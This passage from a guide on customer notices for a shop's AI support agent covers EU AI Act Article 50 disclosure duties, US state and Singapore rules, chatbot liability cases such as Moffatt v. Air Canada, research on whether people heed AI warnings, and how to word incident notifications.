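| That it is an AI | "Hi, I'm Sam, your personal assistant!" | "You are chatting with an AI system that acts for our shop. It is not a person." |
| What it can do and read | "I can help with anything!" | "After you log in, it can read your orders and make small refunds. Our staff decide larger ones." |
| Where it may be wrong | "AI can make mistakes." | "It sometimes gets our returns rules wrong. Check the deadline on the returns page." |
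| What the shop records | "We may monitor chats for quality." | "We keep this chat for 90 days, or longer if we are investigating a problem. Our staff read some chats." |
| How to get help | "Contact us for more information." | "Type 'person' to reach our staff, 9 to 6 on weekdays. To report a problem at any hour, press Report." |

The first and last sentences belong at the top of the chat, before the customer types anything. The sentence about orders doesn't need to appear until the customer logs in, and the one about returns should appear next to an answer about returns. The recording notice can link to a page with details such as how long the shop keeps the log of tool calls and which company stores it.

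### A notice for each threat

Customers also need some sentences that apply only when a particular threat is close.

| Threat | Where it appears | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | Under any order details | "Your data is completely safe with us." | "Not your order? Press Report, and someone on duty will look at it now." |
| T2: undeserved refund | When a claim goes to staff | "Our system has flagged your claim as suspicious." | "A member of our staff will decide this refund and email you by tomorrow evening." |
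| T3: invented policy | Under answers about the shop's rules | "Please verify all information." | "This answer comes from our returns page [link]. If the two differ, press Report." |
| T4: deceptive email | In fixed emails to unconfirmed addresses | "This is a genuine message from our secure AI system." | "Someone gave our shop this address. If it wasn't you, you can ignore this message." |

The T2 message contains no fraud warning because most people whose claims go to staff are honest, and a warning would reveal to a dishonest customer that the fraud score had flagged the claim. The shop can record "no fraud notice" and these reasons in the register, next to the neutral message.

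The weak T4 wording is useless because a phisher can copy it. Good forgeries will also include any sentence meant to show that an email is genuine.

### Who has to inform people under Article 50

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that the AI Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, did not change this duty.

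The duty to inform therefore falls mainly on the provider. Deployers must also give notice for deepfakes, some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data. The shop does none of this at present, but it would have to notify callers if it added a phone line with software that inferred their mood from their voice.

A deployer can also be the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give several examples, which apply to a shop with European customers roughly as follows.

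| How the shop got its agent | Who must make sure it informs people |
|---|---|
| It bought a finished agent that a vendor sells under the vendor's name | The vendor |
| It built the agent itself and runs it under its own name | The shop |
| It hired a contractor to build the agent and runs it under its own name | The shop |
| It retrained a vendor's agent and runs the result under its own name | The shop for the new version, and the vendor for the original |

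It is harder to tell who the provider is when a shop takes a finished agent, gives it the shop's name and colours, and connects its own order and refund tools. In the Commission's example of a vendor that remains the provider, customers use the product without modifications or additional components. A shop that adds components may be closer to being a provider than it thinks. It can ask a lawyer, but it should also settle in the contract who writes the opening message and who may change it, though customers will blame the shop for a missing notice regardless of the contract.

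The guidelines' formal status is slightly unclear. On 20 July 2026, the Commission approved only the content of a draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that formal adoption would follow once all language versions were ready, and that the guidelines would apply only from then. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, but gives no separate date for formal adoption. This uncertainty is of limited importance because the guidelines are non-binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and Article 50 itself binds companies regardless.

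### When, where and how clearly

A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but almost no customer-facing company should rely on this exception. The provider has to judge obviousness from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed and observant member of the system's likely audience, and the European Commission wants that person to have almost no doubt. If the public can use the agent, the audience includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The Commission's examples of obvious cases include coding tools for professional developers and assistants for trained staff. It says helpdesk chatbots do not qualify.

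The notice has to arrive at the latest when a person first interacts with the system, and at least once at the start of each session. The Commission rejects several common shortcuts when a company uses them alone:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a mark that only software can read
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical statement that the system uses a language model

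The law firm Ropes & Gray also considers "agent" a vague word. Many companies call their human support staff agents, so a customer can easily think it means a person.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, which it says include complaints handling. The shop's agent handles complaints all day, so it should have a small "AI" label that stays on the screen, which would cover most conversations, and a reminder before a refund. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. Before launch, testers can ask it "Are you a real person?" in several ways and languages, and the shop can add the question to its fixed test set.

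Agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, so the better wording in the first table includes "acts for our shop". The Commission suggests a label at the top of emails that an agent writes, which suits the shop's replies to confirmed addresses. But ordinary code sends the fixed acknowledgements, and the Commission leaves simple automatic responses outside the duty.

The shop's first release stage, in which staff check and send the agent's drafts, probably needs no AI notice either, because a person who properly reviews a reply and sends it is the one talking to the customer. Clicking "send" without reading the draft would not count as review, and neither would just being able to step in.

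The notice must meet the accessibility rules that already apply to the product, and the Act adds none of its own. Some of the people who most need the notice would miss it if a screen reader skipped the label or if the text were grey on a grey background. Where the audience may include children, the Commission wants wording that they can understand, and "You are chatting with a computer, not a person" would meet that requirement.

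Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement. Ropes & Gray expects these authorities to interpret the rules differently at times, which is a reason to follow the stricter interpretation where it adds only a few words.

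### US states and Singapore

US states have their own rules, and several are narrower than Europe's.

| State | When a business must disclose the AI |
|---|---|
| Maine, since September 2025 | When a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human |
| Utah, as amended in 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks; in some high-risk conversations, licensed professionals must disclose it unasked |
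| California, since July 2019 | When a business would otherwise use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something |

Under Utah's law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules also can't defend itself by arguing that the AI made the offending statement. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is stricter but exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. The shop should check that exemption again if it gives its agent a personality and encourages customers to chat for fun.

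A shop that clearly tells users at the start of every conversation that they are talking to an AI would satisfy the basic disclosure rule in all three states. A single notice is also easier to test than one that changes by location.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agents asks for more information. IMDA's baseline is that users should be told the agent's range of actions, its access to data and their own responsibilities. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* distinguishes customers from employees who build agents into their work. Customers should be told about the agent's limitations and have a person to turn to. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* also includes data handling in what should be disclosed.

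A company that met only Article 50's AI-interaction duty could leave its customers unaware of nearly everything in the shop's first table. Singapore's list is a better checklist for writing notices, though "the user's own responsibilities" needs care. The shop can reasonably ask customers to report a stranger's order, but asking them to verify everything its agent writes shifts the shop's work onto them, and at least one tribunal has refused to accept that.

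### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its reply linked to a page with the actual rule, that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused it.

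In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, in effect treating it as a separate legal entity. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

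That reasoning casts doubt on the shop's T3 notice, which tells customers to check the returns page. Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the correct page, and the link did not help the airline. However, the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and it didn't have to decide whether a plain warning beside the answer would have changed the result.

A US court later gave warnings more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025. It dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT summary that accused him of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned that the output could be wrong. The journalist who received the summary had seen those warnings, had reasons to doubt the text and soon found out it was false.

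A shop shouldn't take much comfort from *Walters*, because nobody in that case had acted on the false statement, and ChatGPT is a general tool that people can ask about anything. By contrast, a customer who asks a shop about its own returns policy is asking the best possible source. If a warning that the agent may be wrong were enough to excuse the shop, a company could publish any terms it liked and disown them later. It is safer to assume that the shop will have to honour its agent's promises or pay compensation, and to treat the notice as a way to reduce how often that happens.

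### Whether people act on notices

Telling people they are talking to an AI can greatly change how they behave. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot knew less, although it was the same chatbot.

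People have become far more used to AI since then, and a support chat is not a sales call, but the experiment still explains why companies are tempted to write "Hi, I'm Sam". Disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced the damage to sales, but Article 50 doesn't allow European companies to wait. Disclosure made customers trust the chatbot less, but the experiment doesn't show that labels make people better at spotting wrong answers.

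Experiments on accuracy warnings come closer to T3. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

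Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three aids, including a written disclaimer, on 400 people. The aids reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. One would expect this of a disclaimer that never changes, since it carries no information about the answer above it.

The same point applies more strongly to the shop. If the source comparison works as hoped, customers will be given about 36 invented policies a year in roughly 1.5 million policy conversations. A warning under every answer would be unnecessary about 40,000 times for each time it was needed. If every customer followed it and took 30 seconds to check the returns page, together they would spend 33 hours a day checking answers that were nearly all correct. In practice they will learn to ignore it, an effect the Commission calls "banner blindness".

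Users are more likely to heed a warning that appears only when there is reason for doubt. If the help pages don't cover a question, the agent can write, "I can't find a rule about this. Our staff can tell you." Such a warning is only as reliable as the agent's check of its answer against the source documents.

The shop can also test how well its notice works. Suppose it gives 200 volunteers a test chat that contains a false returns deadline and shows the notice to half of them. If 10 of the 100 people without the notice open the returns page, compared with 25 of the 100 who see it, the notice probably helps, by between 5 and 25 percentage points. But 75 people saw the notice and still relied on the false deadline. On that evidence, the register should list the notice as a minor defence.

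### How much to reveal about the safeguards

Customers can fairly ask how the shop protects them. Before using the agent, someone hiding from a violent former partner may want to know whether it can see their home address. Openness also helps outside researchers report flaws. Secrecy is a poor defence because outsiders may discover even the agent's hidden instructions.

Giving users more detail can also help attackers, as a filter's confidence score probably helped the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' paper. Similarly, if the shop announced that each customer could have one automatic damage refund every six months, some people would make a false claim each time they became eligible.

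The shop can resolve much of this disagreement by sorting its safeguards by whether they still work when everyone knows them. Knowing that the order tool accepts only the customer's own pass doesn't help an attacker, so the shop can tell people. A fraud score becomes less useful with every detail that gets out. The shop can disclose that it checks claims and that staff decide some of them, without giving thresholds.

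It is less clear whether to publish the $50 limit. Honest customers would like to know when they will have to wait for a person, but publishing the limit invites claims for $49. Keeping it secret delays dishonest customers only briefly, since they can find it in two or three attempts, and the caps per customer and per day apply either way. The better wording above uses "small refunds" instead of the figure, but publishing the figure is also defensible.

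The managing director, the assessor and the hired testers should still see the safeguards in full, because they are the people who decide.

### Promises the shop can't keep

Each notice is also a claim about the system, and it can be false. "Your chat is private" is false if staff read a sample of chats. "We delete your chat after 90 days" is false once the shop suspends deletion to investigate an incident, so better wording includes that exception.

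Some false promises are harder to spot, such as "we will not write to you again", which the shop might want to put at the end of its T4 message. The mail server sends a fixed acknowledgement each time an email fails the sender check, so if an outsider forged the same address twice, the shop would write to that address again.

A workable rule is to allow "never", "only" and "always" in a notice only where ordinary code enforces the statement and someone tests it regularly. "The chat can open only the orders on your account" passes because the order database enforces it. "The chat never gives out wrong information" fails because the launch criteria allow the source comparison to miss a few false promises in every hundred. Even a permitted "only" becomes false if an update breaks the code that enforces it. The register should therefore link each notice to the control it depends on, so that whoever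 switches off the control also removes the statement.

Overpromising can also break the law. The European Commission points out that Article 50 leaves existing consumer law in place, including the ban on misleading statements about the main characteristics of a service. A shop that advertises a "leak-proof" agent may get into more legal trouble than one that makes no claim about leaks.

A notice also can't replace a missing control, and the shop can see why by comparing who reads it with who gets hurt.

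| Threat | Who reads the notice in time | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | The person who sees a stranger's order | The stranger |
| T2: undeserved refund | The person making the claim | The shop |
| T3: invented policy | The customer who asked | The same customer |
| T4: deceptive email | The outsider who uses the chat | Someone who has never opened it |

T3 is the only threat for which the warning reaches the person it is meant to protect, and even then most people may not act on it. For T1, a notice can at best prompt the wrong recipient to report the leak after the data has gone. If a team writes "users are informed" in the permission or guardrail column of the register, that row is still missing a control.

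The one respectable argument for launching with a notice instead of a control applies to harmless features. For an agent that suggests gift ideas, a control may be more trouble than all the bad suggestions combined, and a notice saying "These are only ideas" is enough. The argument fails when the harm is serious or falls on someone other than the user.

### Notices after an incident

When something goes wrong, the shop has to write to people who are worried, angry or unaware that anything happened. It should draft these messages before launch and leave blanks for the facts of the incident.

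| Threat | Whom to tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | The customer whose data leaked, the person who received it, and the regulator where the law requires | The same day if anyone may be in danger |
| T2: undeserved refund | Honest customers whose refunds are now slower | When the delay begins |
| T3: invented policy | Every customer who received the same false promise | Before they are likely to act on it |
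| T4: deceptive email | Everyone who received the email, customer or not | Within hours |

For customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation sets minimum rules for T1. A company must report a personal data breach to the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. US state laws mostly cover items such as social security and card numbers, so a leaked order history may create no legal duty to notify. The shop should tell the customer anyway, because a list of purchases can reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

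Such messages usually open with "We recently became aware of an incident that may have affected some of your information. We take your privacy seriously," from which a customer learns almost nothing. A better notice would say "On 12 March, our AI chat showed your name and the items in one order to another customer. We have switched off order lookups while we fix the fault. If this puts you at risk, call this number, and someone will answer right away." The shop may add that the other customer did not see the street address, but only if the log proves it.

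The message should avoid jargon about models. It should not use an unexpected AI error as an excuse, because the company chose to use the agent. The message should also leave out how the attack worked until the company has fixed the flaw, because other people could copy the attack.

A notice sent in the first hours may name the wrong customers or understate the leak, and a correction makes the shop look careless. But waiting until the investigation ends leaves people exposed when they could be protecting themselves. The shop can first send a short message with what it knows and when it will write again, and a full one later. If a customer's address may have reached a violent former partner, the shop should phone the customer.

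The notice for T3 needs a different tone, because the customer may not know there is a problem. Staff can search the saved conversations for the same false promise and write to the customers who received it, for example, "On 3 March our chat told you that you could return an opened kettle within 90 days. Our rule is 30 days, but we will accept yours until 1 June because that is what we told you." A message that only corrected the rule would leave the customer to pay for the shop's mistake, and the customer could use it as evidence in a small claims case.

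T4 is the most awkward threat to warn people about, because the warning will come from the same shop address as the deceptive email they have just received. The shop should send plain text with no links or attachments, ask for nothing, and tell people to type the shop's web address themselves to find the same warning on the home page. Some people will reasonably delete the email as another fraud, so the home page notice has to make sense without it.
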